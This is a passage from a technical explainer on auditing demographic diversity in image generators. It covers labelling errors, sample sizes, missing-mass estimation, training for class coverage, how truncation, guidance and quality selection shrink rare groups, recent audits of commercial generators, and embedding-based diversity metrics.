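Labelling errors affect the at-least-one rule more than they affect class frequencies, because one wrong label is enough to make an absent class count as present. If a labeller gives a class's label to 5% of people outside it, the class will seem present in 56% of 16-image sets (1 − 0.95^16) and 92% of 50-image sets, even if the generator never draws it. Larger sets reduce the effect of chance but make these false detections more likely. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would make an absent class seem present in 39.5% of batches of 50, the batch size in *Diverse Diffusion*.

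One remedy is to require more than one image. With a threshold of three images out of 16, the 5% false-positive rate makes an absent class seem present in only 4% of sets. But a class that makes up 10% of the images would reach the threshold in just 21% of sets, even with perfect labels. It is usually better to have a person check the few images that carry a rare label. This takes little work and removes the false positives, although it doesn't find members of the class that the labeller missed.

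### How many images does it take to see every class?

Seeing every class at least once takes longer than seeing any particular one. Probability theorists call this the coupon-collector problem, after a shopper who buys packets until they have every coupon in a series. If D classes are equally common, the average number of images needed is

D × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D)

If all classes are equally likely, seeing each one at least once takes on average about 11 images for 5 classes, 29 for 10, and 110 for 28 joint classes of gender, age and race. Most of those images are needed to find the last few classes. When frequencies are unequal, the rarest class mostly determines the total. A class that makes up 1% of images takes 100 images on average to appear.

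Filling a set with the right number of images from each class is even harder. Jiang and colleagues studied how many images a user must request if they can only request images and discard some of them. If a class should make up 10% of the set but only 1% of generated images belong to it, a set of 50 needs five such images on average, which takes about 500 draws.

The selection procedure described earlier generates an average of 1/(1 − Δ) images for each usable one. No method that matches the target exactly can have a lower average, but this procedure needs to know the class frequencies. Jiang and colleagues give a procedure that does not. It draws a random list of wanted classes according to the target, then generates images until it can fill the list. They prove that the average number of images generated per usable one approaches the minimum as the list gets longer. A version that limits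 the number of draws, combined with prompts that named the classes, needed about three HiDream images for each one it returned and came very close to equal shares of all 16 classes.

Labelling errors limit what any such procedure can achieve. If only 70% of the images labelled as a class really belong to it, and the proportion is lower under every other label, then selecting images by label cannot produce a set in which more than 70% belong to the class.

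### Estimating what hasn't appeared

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the frequency of a class that the auditor has named in advance. When the list of possible classes is very long or open-ended, as with combinations of many attributes, an auditor may want to know how much of the generator's output lies in classes that haven't appeared yet. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this the missing probability mass, which equals the chance that the next image will show a new class.

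The Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953, is

missing share ≈ (number of classes seen exactly once) / (number of images)

If four joint classes appear exactly once among 100 portraits, the estimated chance that the next portrait belongs to an unseen class is 4%. Classes seen once tend to be nearly as rare as classes not seen at all, so many single appearances suggest that the sample has missed others.

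*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model to one question, which fell into six groups of meaning. Three groups contained a single answer, so the estimated chance that the next answer would fall in an unseen group was 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% assumed in the example. The number of unseen groups was much harder to estimate. The example assumed 21, each with a frequency of 1%, but a standard estimator by Chao, which uses the groups seen once and twice, gave 2.25. An auditor can therefore have a good idea of how often new classes will turn up without knowing how many remain unseen.

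In small samples, even the first estimate is unstable. If one of the three single answers had appeared twice, replacing an answer from the largest group, the estimate would have fallen from 20% to 13%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case average squared error for n images between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, or a typical error of up to about 20 percentage points for 16 images and 8 points for 100. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls unstable estimates towards 50%, but in their tests on artificial distributions it estimated the missing share about as well as plain Good–Turing.

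Labelling errors are also a problem for image audits. The estimate depends on the number of classes seen exactly once, and a single mislabelled portrait can create such a class.

### Training a generator to show every class

Onoda and colleagues turned class coverage into a training goal. For a set of k images, they take the best score that any image achieves for each class and add up these best scores. If every image simply belongs to one class or another, the total is the number of classes present, and its average over many sets is

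Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

Here q_d is the frequency of class d for the prompt. For single images (k = 1), this sum is always 1, whatever the frequencies, so training on them does not reward variety. For larger sets, the sum is highest when all classes are equally common. Increases in frequency also count for much more when a class is rare. With sets of five, an extra percentage point raises the sum about 36 times as much for a class at 2% as for a class at 60%.

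In practice the scores are probabilities from CLIP, which matches images with descriptions. An image gets credit for a class only if it has the highest score in its set, and the credit is the gap between its score and the second highest. If five portraits have scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for "Indian", the first gets a credit of 0.5. If the second also scored 0.8, neither would get any credit, because removing one of them would not lower the set's score. For each prompt, the program generates 16 images and averages each image's credit over all the groups of five that include it. Training then makes images with high credit more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version.

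The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 versions of the prompt "a photo of the face of a person", which varied in style, setting and expression. They tested it on 200 occupations that it hadn't seen in training, with 16 images each. For comparison, they also trained the same model by scoring each image separately, and by a count-based method that rewards images whose class is rare among the candidates. The table gives the results for five races, with FairFace as the labeller. The last column gives the average result for a generator that is equally likely to produce each race for every prompt.

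| | Original model | Single-image training | Count-based training | Coverage training | Equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Score, all images pooled | 0.494 | 0.521 | 0.561 | 0.771 | 1 |
| Average number of races per prompt | 3.32 | 3.52 | 3.58 | 3.70 | 4.86 |
| Prompts that show all five races | 9% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 86% |
| Prompts that show the scarcest race | 33% | 47% | 48% | 47% | 97% |

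Coverage training does much better than the other methods on the pooled Fairness Score. The share of portraits labelled White fell from 57% to 27%, while the share labelled Black rose from 3% to 8% and the share labelled Indian rose from 6% to 14%. Scores from two other labellers also improved, and automatic measures of image quality didn't decline.

The three methods are much closer together in coverage per prompt. Single-image training hardly changed the Fairness Score but achieved more than half of the gain in prompts that show all five races. One likely reason is that it raised the share of Black people from 3.4% to 5.7%. That increase has little effect on overall balance, but if images were drawn independently and the share were the same for every prompt, it would raise the chance that a 16-image set includes at least one Black person from 43% to 61%.

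With ten joint classes of race and gender, the Fairness Score rose from 0.530 to 0.746 after training, but the share of prompts whose images showed all ten classes rose only from 0% to 0.2%. Even if all ten were equally likely, 16 images would include every class for only 7% of prompts. How often the scarcest class appears is more informative, and that rose from 13.5% of prompts before training to 23.8% after.

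The method can only reward classes that the generator already produces at least occasionally. Its gains also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked for "a professional headshot of" someone in the same occupations, the Fairness Score rose only from 0.332 to 0.448.

### Why pooled balance and coverage per prompt come apart

After training, all five races appeared in 19% of the 16-image sets. If every prompt had matched the pooled frequencies that FairFace measured, the figure would have been about 65%. Chance can't explain a gap of 46 percentage points over 200 prompts, so the frequencies must differ a great deal from one occupation to another. For the original model, the observed figure was 9%, compared with about 20% if every prompt had matched its pooled frequencies.

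Such differences cancel out in the pooled frequencies but not in coverage. Suppose a class makes up 20% of the images for one prompt and none for another, so its pooled frequency is 10%. With 16 images per prompt, it is present in 97% of the sets for the first prompt and 0% for the second, an average of 49%. If its frequency were 10% for both prompts, it would be present in 81% of sets. Shifting the class's images from the second prompt to the first therefore raises presence by only 16 points for the first, because most of its sets already contained the class, and lowers it by 81 points for the second. A generator could draw only White nurses, only Black athletes, only Asian scientists, and so on across the occupations, and still have a perfect pooled Fairness Score.

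In Balestrio's audit, for example, women made up 61.5% of all 3,200 images, but 94% of Gemini's and 29% of GPT's. GPT's share also varied by prompt. It was 72.5% for "someone" but only 0.8% for "a human being". At GPT's pooled frequency of 29%, nearly every set of 16 images would include a woman, but at the frequency for "a human being", only about 12% of sets would.

Differences between prompts also affect training. When Onoda and colleagues repeated their experiment for gender with the generator FLUX.1-dev, the original model drew 91% women for a sample of the neutral training prompts but 65% men for the test occupations. Training pushed the model towards drawing more men, which helped balance the images for the training prompts but not for the test occupations, where men were already the majority. The share of training prompts whose images showed both genders rose from 48% to 62%, while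 the share for the test occupations stayed at 52%.

They then trained on a different set of occupations, and this time the results improved for the test occupations too. Coverage training reached a higher pooled Fairness Score than the count-based method (0.795 against 0.762), but the count-based method showed both genders for more prompts (61% against 56%). Coverage training might therefore suit someone building a large collection of portraits to train another program, though they should still check that gender doesn't follow occupation too closely. Someone who offers users 16 pictures at a time has reason to prefer the count-based method.

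Some audits avoid the problem by keeping prompts separate. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of social biases, calculates the mix of sexes, races and ages for each prompt before it computes any score. But this requires enough images per prompt. With 16 images per prompt and ten equally common classes, a perfect generator would have a Δ of 1 for 93% of prompts, so an average of those scores would mostly reflect the size of the sets. Auditors with only small sets can pool the images to estimate overall frequencies. They can also report, for each class, how many prompts produced it at least once, next to the number expected from a generator that meets the target for every prompt.

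## Do image generators make rare groups rarer?

In the best-controlled experiments, face generators roughly reproduced the racial make-up of their training data until someone adjusted them to make better-looking pictures. After that, the rarest groups appeared less often or not at all. The evidence for text-to-image systems is weaker. Researchers still dispute whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the skew in its public training data, and nobody outside OpenAI or Google can make the comparison for those companies' generators. Audits of these systems show skew relative to some other target, such as the workforce, rather than the training data. If 97% of a generator's portraits show White people, the output is badly skewed compared with the world's population, but the generator has not reduced the share of non-White people if 97% of the people in its training images were also White.

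### Face generators that mostly copy their data

In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) built three training sets of 12,000 FairFace photographs. The sets were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, and the rest of each set was White. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller datasets, on each set and paid online workers to label 1,000 images from each generator. In every case, the training share fell within the 95% confidence interval around the generated share. The same was true of a generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. By the workers' labels, FFHQ is 69% White, 4% Black and 27% other.

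These tests could have missed a moderate loss. With 1,000 images, the interval for a class at 20% is about ±2.5 percentage points, or an eighth of the class. Among FFHQ's Black and White faces, about 5.5% are Black, and the interval is roughly ±1.7 points, so a loss of nearly a third of the Black faces would fit within it.

Zameshina and colleagues found that 71.55% of StyleGAN2's faces were White and 4.64% were Black. If they used the common version of StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, those shares are close to the ones in the training data, so the generator reproduced a severe skew but added little to it.

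Diffusion models can also closely match how often attributes appear in their data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained several generators on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "male" and "young". The generators took no prompts and used no guidance. The researchers generated 10,000 images at a time and labelled them with the same classifier they used on real photographs. For their large diffusion model, the average difference in frequency between generated and real images was as low as 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes such as "eyeglasses" and 3.25 points for attributes that vary by degree, such as "young". A smaller diffusion model and BigGAN, a GAN from 2018, had larger differences.

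Part of the contrast between the two kinds of attribute comes from the classifier that labels the faces. It gives each face a score for "young" and applies the label above a cutoff. Many faces score close to that cutoff, so if a generator makes everyone look slightly older, many labels change. Few faces score close to the cutoff for "eyeglasses", so a similarly small shift changes almost none. Ethnicity labels that classifiers assign unreliably, such as Latino, may well behave more like "young", although Zhang and colleagues did not test them.

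Their averages also ignore the direction of each difference, so they don't show whether rare attributes became rarer. And a difference of less than a point can be large for a rare attribute. Only about 2% of CelebA's faces are bald, so a drop of 0.71 points would remove more than a third of them.

### Few examples

A class that makes up 2% of the training images supplies only about 2% of the corrections to the network. If its members look very different from one another, each kind of face within the class has few examples, and the network can lower its overall error more by improving common faces than by learning these rare ones.

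Yu and colleagues tested this on StyleGAN2, using 30,000 CelebA photographs. For each photograph, they searched for the starting noise that made the generator reproduce it most closely. A large remaining error means that the generator can't make a face like that one. Errors were highest for attributes that were rare or whose faces varied more, and error had a rank correlation of 0.75 with a combined measure of rarity and variety.

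They then chose four small groups and measured recall, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of a group's real variety the generator can reproduce. They also trained a separate version of the generator for each group, requiring it to produce an image near every real image of that group.

| Group | Share of photographs | Recall, StyleGAN2 | Recall, trained to include the group |
|---|---|---|---|
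| Eyeglasses | 6% | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Bald | 2% | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Narrow eyes and heavy make-up | 4% | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Bags under eyes, high cheekbones and "attractive" | 4% | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The last two groups are equally rare, but StyleGAN2 covered the last one about as well as it covered the whole dataset (0.73). Rarity alone therefore doesn't determine how well a generator learns a group. These figures measure which faces the generator can make, not how often it makes them.

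### Selecting the best-looking images

Zameshina and colleagues studied EvolGAN, a program that runs a face generator up to 40 times per image, searching for the starting noise that produces the picture with the highest automatic quality score. When they applied it to StyleGAN2 with 40 runs per image, the share of White faces rose from 71.55% to 81.25%, and the share of Black faces fell from 4.64% to 0%.

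That 0% is weak evidence by itself. The researchers give no sample size for these figures, and 81.25% is exactly 13 out of 16. If they labelled only 16 images, a group with a frequency of 4.64% would be missing by chance 47% of the time. The starting figures are also hard to reconcile with another table in the same paper, where the same classifier assigns 52.2% of StyleGAN2's faces to the largest ethnicity class and 12.4% to the smallest.

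Their results for an older generator, a progressive GAN, are more convincing because diversity loss (Δ) grows steadily with the amount of selection. The table gives Δ when the program draws starting noise at random and keeps the best image.

| Runs per image | Δ for four ethnicity classes, compared with training data | Δ for the low-aesthetics class, compared with the unselected generator |
|---|---|---|
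| No selection | 0.314 | 0 by definition |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 0.644 | 0.785 |
| 40 | 0.738 | 0.876 |

The low-aesthetics class is the 20% of images that a second program rated lowest for aesthetics. A Δ of 0.876 means that the frequency of this class fell from about 20% to 2.5%, compared with the original generator rather than the training data. This drop is close to the selection's intended effect, since selecting for quality tends to remove unattractive images.

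The ethnicity figures matter more. Before any selection, the ethnicity class with the largest shortfall had 31% fewer images than it should have had, and with 40 runs it had 74% fewer. The 31% shortfall conflicts with the near-perfect copying that Maluleke and colleagues found, perhaps because the generator was older or because a program assigned the labels. The search method also affects Δ. When the search changed only some of the noise values at each step, Δ rose only from 0.312 to 0.350 over the same range of runs, though this search may also have improved the pictures less.

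Selection changes class frequencies only if quality scores differ between classes. Zameshina and colleagues found a modest difference. Membership of the largest ethnicity class had a rank correlation of 0.16 with the technical quality score and 0.22 with the aesthetics score, while the correlations for the other three classes were between −0.11 and 0.06. They suspect that the generator draws common kinds of faces better.

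Small differences in quality scores can have large effects because the image kept comes from the top of the range. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a generator's images and its scores average half a standard deviation lower than everyone else's. If scores follow a bell curve, the group's share falls to about 2.2% when the program keeps the best of 10 images, and to about 1.6% when it keeps the best of 40.

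Human judges can have a similar effect. Maluleke and colleagues asked workers which of two faces was more likely to be fake. The most convincing faces of each race came disproportionately from generators trained on many faces of that race, which supports the explanation that generators draw rare groups less well. But the workers also preferred real photographs of White people to real photographs of Black people in 55.2% of comparisons (±2.3 points). Selection by these workers would therefore reduce the share of Black faces even if a generator drew both groups equally well. The experiment doesn't show whether the workers had this preference because the photographs of Black people were technically worse or because the workers were biased.

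Zameshina and colleagues also tried to repair the loss by discarding surplus images. When they chose which images to discard using four features from the ethnicity classifier, they removed between 36% and 93% of the loss, depending on the generator and search method. They then repeated the test without any information about ethnicity, using features from a program that recognises emotions. This reduced the average Δ over 18 comparisons only from 0.431 to 0.395. That was the best result from 19 settings, three of which made the loss very slightly worse, though a fresh run of the best setting gave 0.395 again. Restoring the right mix of facial expressions changes the mix of ethnicities only to the extent that the two are correlated, so this approach offers little protection to groups that a developer hasn't thought of.

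### Moving towards the average face

GAN developers often improve image quality with a shortcut called truncation. StyleGAN first converts the noise into an intermediate list of numbers, w. Truncation moves this list towards its average, w̄:

new w = w̄ + γ × (w − w̄)

Setting the truncation parameter γ to 1 leaves images unchanged, while setting it to 0 makes every image show the same average face. This γ is different from the guidance strength in diffusion models. When Maluleke and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.5 in a generator trained on FFHQ, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0%. Developers use truncation because it makes images look more realistic, and workers found the truncated images more realistic in 58.7% of comparisons.

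The researchers then generated 10,000 images at each of 11 truncation levels and labelled them with a classifier that was 84% accurate. As truncation increased, the majority race in each skewed dataset made up a larger share of the generated images. For example, the generator trained on 80% Black faces produced fewer White faces. Truncation therefore removes whoever differs most from the average of the training data, whatever their race, and in most popular face datasets those people are not White.

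### Stronger prompt guidance

Diffusion models have no truncation setting of this kind, but classifier-free guidance has a similar cost in variety. In an idealised model, where all images of a class fit the prompt equally well, guidance of strength γ has this effect on two classes:

odds with guidance = odds without the prompt × (odds with the prompt at γ = 1 / odds without the prompt)^γ

Suppose women make up half the people that a model draws without a prompt, so the odds of a woman are 1 to 1. With the prompt "an engineer" at γ = 1, women make up 25%, so the odds are 1 to 3. At γ = 2 the odds become 1 to 9, or 10% women, and at γ = 3 they become 1 to 27, or 3.6%.

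Guidance exaggerates the association between the prompt and a class, so it doesn't always make small classes smaller. If women made up 25% of the people drawn both with an "engineer" prompt and with no prompt, the word "engineer" would carry no information about gender, and their share would stay at 25% at any guidance strength. For a prompt such as "a nurse", stronger guidance would usually make men rarer.

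Real diffusion models don't follow this formula exactly. In the earlier experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues, some variety survived even at high settings. Maluleke and colleagues suggested in 2022 testing whether guidance affects the racial makeup of generated images as truncation does, and Zhang and colleagues left guidance out of their experiments to isolate the generator's own effect. The case that guidance causes demographic loss therefore rests mostly on the mathematics and on tests with other kinds of class.

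### Training with rewards

Developers can also build a preference for certain images into the model itself. They generate images, score them with a reward program, such as one that predicts which pictures people will like, and adjust the model to make high-scoring images more likely. A penalty usually discourages large changes from the original model. If training fully succeeds, the result is

new probability of an image ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

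where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a class makes up 5% of the images and each of its images scores lower than everyone else's by an amount equal to β. Its share falls to 1.9%. If the developer halves the penalty, it falls to 0.7%. With no penalty at all, the ideal result is a model that draws only the highest-scoring images, which could all show the same kind of person.

This resembles choosing the best of many images, but it changes the model itself, so users can't avoid it by skipping the selection step. How much any real group loses depends on how the reward program scores images of that group. The reward can also favour variety, as in Onoda and colleagues' training experiment, where the shares of Black and Indian people more than doubled.

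### Training on generated images

Generated pictures that spread online can end up in the training data of later models. Nizam and Davis mention the concern that this feedback could reinforce existing imbalances. For example, if every new generator showed a group 30% less often than its training images did, and developers trained each one only on its predecessor's output, a group that started at 5% would fall to 3.5% after one round, 2.5% after two and 0.8% after five. A 30% loss is about what Zameshina and colleagues measured in the progressive GAN before selection.

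Including real photographs in every training set stops the decline. If the group makes up 5% of the photographs, its share of the output settles at 2.7% when half of each training set is photographs, and at 0.9% when only a tenth is. These figures assume that the relative loss is the same in each round. If people mostly share the best-looking images, images are also selected for quality between rounds, and the loss is larger.

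A group can also disappear by chance, even if each generator copies its data perfectly on average. Once a training set contains no members of a group, later generators have no examples to learn from unless new ones are added. In a training set of millions of images, this is a realistic risk only for very rare joint classes.

### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its training data?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on LAION, a public collection, so researchers can test whether these models lose diversity relative to their training data. The results conflict, as Zhang and colleagues note. Before introducing their DivBench benchmark, Friedrich and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's output with LAION images that resembled the prompt and found that the model sometimes exaggerated the skew in those images. Seshadri and colleagues objected that most of the apparent exaggeration comes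 from differences between prompts and training captions.

They define amplification for an occupation as

|women's share of generated images − 50| − |women's share of training images − 50|

with both shares in percent. A positive result means that the generated images are further from an even split. The table gives the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the comparison becomes stricter.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
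|---|---|
| All training captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look more faithful than it is. When a caption states a gender, as in "female mechanic", the model matched it in 98.4% of cases, so such captions can show almost no amplification. For captions without gender words, amplification averaged 2.05 points. The researchers treat the experiment as a lower bound because few users write prompts that read like training captions.

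The 4.35-point average also combines very different results for different prompts. After both restrictions, amplification was 1.11 points for occupation prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of". The difference from zero was statistically significant for two of the four prompts. The method leaves out occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other. For example, if women appeared in most of an occupation's training images but a minority of its generated ones, they would have become rarer, and the average would leave out that occupation.

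The dispute is partly about which question to ask. Matched captions are the right comparison for testing whether the model has correctly learned the link between words and pictures, and by that standard Stable Diffusion amplifies bias much less than it first seemed to. They are less suitable for testing whether users see the people who were in the data. Women make up 40% of LAION's engineer images whose captions mention gender, 10% of those whose captions don't, and 25% overall. A user who types only "engineer" gets something like the second group, so the women in the first group are in effect missing, although the model can still draw them on request.

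Caption habits are therefore a separate cause of loss. They lead the model to connect women engineers with "female engineer" rather than "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type, which would address this cause without adding or removing pictures.

### Audits of current systems

OpenAI and Google could test their own generators for loss by labelling a sample of training images and publishing the class frequencies. Without those figures, outside auditors can measure only skew.

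GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 are the newest OpenAI and Google models with human-checked results. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested both in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*. They generated ten images per model for each of 25 prompts from university course materials, such as a request for a picture of an engineer testing software. Two people agreed on labels for gender and skin tone. The table compares this audit with two larger ones that used the classifier DeepFace.

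| Audit | Generator | Images and prompts | Class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balestri | GPT Image 1.5 | 1,600 images, four neutral prompts such as "a person" | 29% women; 96.9% White, 2.4% Black, 0.4% Latino, 0.4% Asian |
| Balestri | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 1,600 images, same prompts | 94% women; 95.9% White, 2.6% Latino, 1.4% Middle Eastern, no Black or Asian people |
| *Newer Is Not Fairer* | Four versions of Stable Diffusion | 8,000 images, 20 occupations in five wordings | 24% women; 59% White, 10% Black, 0.7% Indian |
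| Entezami and colleagues | GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 | 500 images, 25 software-engineering prompts | Single people mostly male and light-skinned; groups more balanced |

The male majority in single portraits of software engineers could match the profession, since about 74% of American bachelor's students in computer science are men. The results for "a person" are harder to justify, because no country's population is 94% women and the world's population is far from 96% White.

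GPT and Gemini, the two generators in Balestri's audit, produced almost the same mix of race labels but differed in skin tone. Nearly 90% of the GPT portraits fell into the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick types, while Gemini's extended further into the middle of the scale. Balestri attributes some of this difference to blush and warm make-up on the women who dominate Gemini's output. Both models also favoured young adults, with an average estimated age of 31.7 for GPT and 26.5 for Gemini.

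A newer model can improve on one attribute and get worse on another. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that men made up 77% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, 81% from SDXL and 70% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On average, women fell short of their share of the American workforce by 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 31 in SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The White share of the images rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. All these gaps are skew because the study compared the images with workforce statistics and not with LAION, the public training data for version 1.5.

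Other recent audits had similar findings. Mucher and colleagues found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast underrepresented Black people relative to the census for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found mostly light skin tones in 12 occupations, though it used only ten images per occupation from each model. The audit with the most generators, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), covers 27, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. But 30,240 of its 51,300 images come from prompts that state the person's sex and ethnicity or nationality, so those images can't show whom a generator draws by default.

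Entezami and colleagues found better balance in pictures of groups, but this may not hold for other prompts. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, cite a test in which over 74% of DALL-E 3's pictures of two people in contrasting roles followed gender stereotypes, even where its pictures of one person went against them. They also found that some methods for balancing a generator's output make the people within each picture more alike. These methods apply one correction to the whole scene, so a prompt for "a group of nurses" might produce one picture of men and another of women. The frequencies look better over many pictures, but each picture can show less variety than without the correction.

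Asking for missing groups can bring them back, as in the HiDream experiment described earlier. When Raza and colleagues added requests for diversity to prompts about occupations, Imagen 4 and SDXL Turbo produced much more varied people, but DALL-E 3's output changed very little.

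## Can diversity be measured without naming classes?

An audit that counts people by ethnicity and gender would not detect that a generator had stopped producing images of people in wheelchairs. Researchers can avoid a fixed list of classes by measuring how varied the images' embeddings are. Some of these measures compare the generated images only with one another, while others compare them with real images. Both kinds can reveal a general loss of variety, but they hardly change when a small group disappears, and most ways of detecting that disappearance involve naming the group.

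### Averages over pairs of images

The simplest scores compare every pair of images in a set and take the average. A set of 16 images has 120 pairs.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), introduced in 2018, is a distance despite its name, so a higher value means two images are less alike, and 0 means they are identical. It passes both images through a neural network and, in several layers, subtracts one image's results from the other's at each position. It then adds up the squared differences, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which image patches look more alike. Because LPIPS compares matching positions, pictures of the same man can score as fairly diverse if he stands in a different place in each one.

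Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two images' embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A diverse set therefore has a low mean cosine similarity, but a high mean LPIPS distance.

Both averages change little when a small group disappears, because few pairs include its members. Suppose images of two people from the same group differ by 0.60 on average, and images of two people from different groups by 0.65. If a minority makes up 2% of the images, only 3.9% of pairs mix the groups, and the mean distance is 0.602. Without the minority, the mean is 0.600. Slightly more varied backgrounds would more than offset that drop.

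Average similarity can also hide repetition. Suppose a set of four portraits contains two pairs of identical images, and the pairs have nothing in common. Two of the six comparisons have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0, so the mean is 0.33. Four different portraits that each have a similarity of 0.33 to the others have the same mean, although a user would see four faces instead of two.

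### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, does distinguish these two sets. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, describe it as the exponential of an entropy. To calculate it for n images, the program first fills an n × n table with the similarity of every image to every other, with 1s on the diagonal because each image is identical to itself. It divides the table by n and computes the table's eigenvalues, λ. These are never negative and add up to 1. Each one is roughly the share of the set that follows one independent pattern. The score is

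Vendi Score = exp( Σ λ_i ln(1/λ_i) )

where eigenvalues of zero add nothing. Here are the results for four images.

| Four images | Eigenvalues | Entropy | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Every two images have a similarity of 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| All completely different | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.39 | 4 |

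The score is therefore an effective number of different images, and it can't exceed the number of images in the set.

If all members of a class looked identical and the classes had nothing in common, the eigenvalues would be the class frequencies, and the Vendi Score would depend only on them. In this artificial case, a set with 70% class A, 20% class B and 10% class C would score 2.23. If class C vanished and the others rose to 78% and 22%, the score would fall to 1.69. Real portraits also vary within each class, so a generator could lose class C and still get a higher score by varying the backgrounds of the remaining portraits.

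The Vendi Score also doesn't measure whether the images are realistic or fit the prompt. If a request for portraits of nurses returned some pictures of dogs and lorries, the score would rise.

### Recall and reference coverage

Comparing the generated images with real ones avoids that problem, because a picture of a lorry is not close to any real portrait. The two standard scores are recall, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues defined it in 2019, and reference coverage, which Naeem and colleagues introduced in 2020. (In DivBench, Friedrich and colleagues use "recall" for a different measure, the share of suitable classes.) *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives the formulas for both scores.

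For reference coverage, the program draws a neighbourhood around each real image in the embedding space. The neighbourhood reaches as far as the image's k-th nearest real neighbour, so it is small where real images are crowded and large where they are sparse. Then

coverage = (real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood) / (all real images)

To compute recall, the program draws neighbourhoods around the generated images in the same way and counts the real images that fall inside at least one.

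For example, suppose the embedding is a single number. Five real images have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and the one at 9 shows someone from a rare group. With k = 1, the neighbourhood of the image at 4 runs from 3 to 5, while that of the image at 9 runs from 4 to 14.

| Generated images | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.9, 2.6, 3.4, 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same five and a malformed image at 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
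| 1.2, 1.9, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

None of these sets contains an image similar to the real one at 9. In the first, both scores correctly treat it as missing. In the second, the malformed image is so far from the other generated images that its neighbourhood stretches from 3.8 to 36.2. This includes the real image at 9, so recall rises to 1. Naeem and colleagues drew the neighbourhoods around real images instead, mainly because of this sensitivity to bad generated images. But coverage fails in the third set, where an ordinary image at 4.2 falls just inside the large neighbourhood of the rare image at 9. Images of people from a small and varied group are likely to be similarly isolated, so a majority face can sometimes count as covering them.

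Even a perfect generator has coverage slightly below 1. If the real and generated sets are equally large and come from the same distribution, each successive neighbour of a real image is as likely to be real as generated. The image remains uncovered if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which happens with probability (1/2)^k. For k = 5, a common choice, expected coverage is about 0.97.

### Why losing a small group barely changes coverage

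Coverage is an average over real images, so each group counts in proportion to its share. If a generator stops producing a class that makes up 2% of the real images, coverage can fall by only about 0.02.

When a class becomes rarer without vanishing, the fall is smaller still. If the generator produces a class at r times its frequency in the real images, the expected coverage of that class is approximately

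1 − 1/(1 + r)^k

The table applies this with k = 5 to a class that makes up 2% of the real images, assuming that the class is well separated from the others in the embedding space and that the generator otherwise works perfectly.

| Share of generated images | Diversity loss (Δ) | Coverage of the class | Coverage of all real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.97 | 0.969 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.968 |
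| 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.963 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.951 |

With 1,000 real images, chance can move overall coverage by about 0.01 in either direction. Coverage therefore can't distinguish a generator that shows the class only a fifth as often as it should from a perfect one. If the generator never shows the class, coverage falls by 0.018, which might be detectable, but a slight loss of variety among the other 98% of people could cause the same fall.

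A balanced reference set makes the loss much easier to detect, but someone still has to decide which groups to balance. If the real images came from ten groups in equal numbers, the disappearance of one group would lower the score by about a tenth.

### Scoring each group separately

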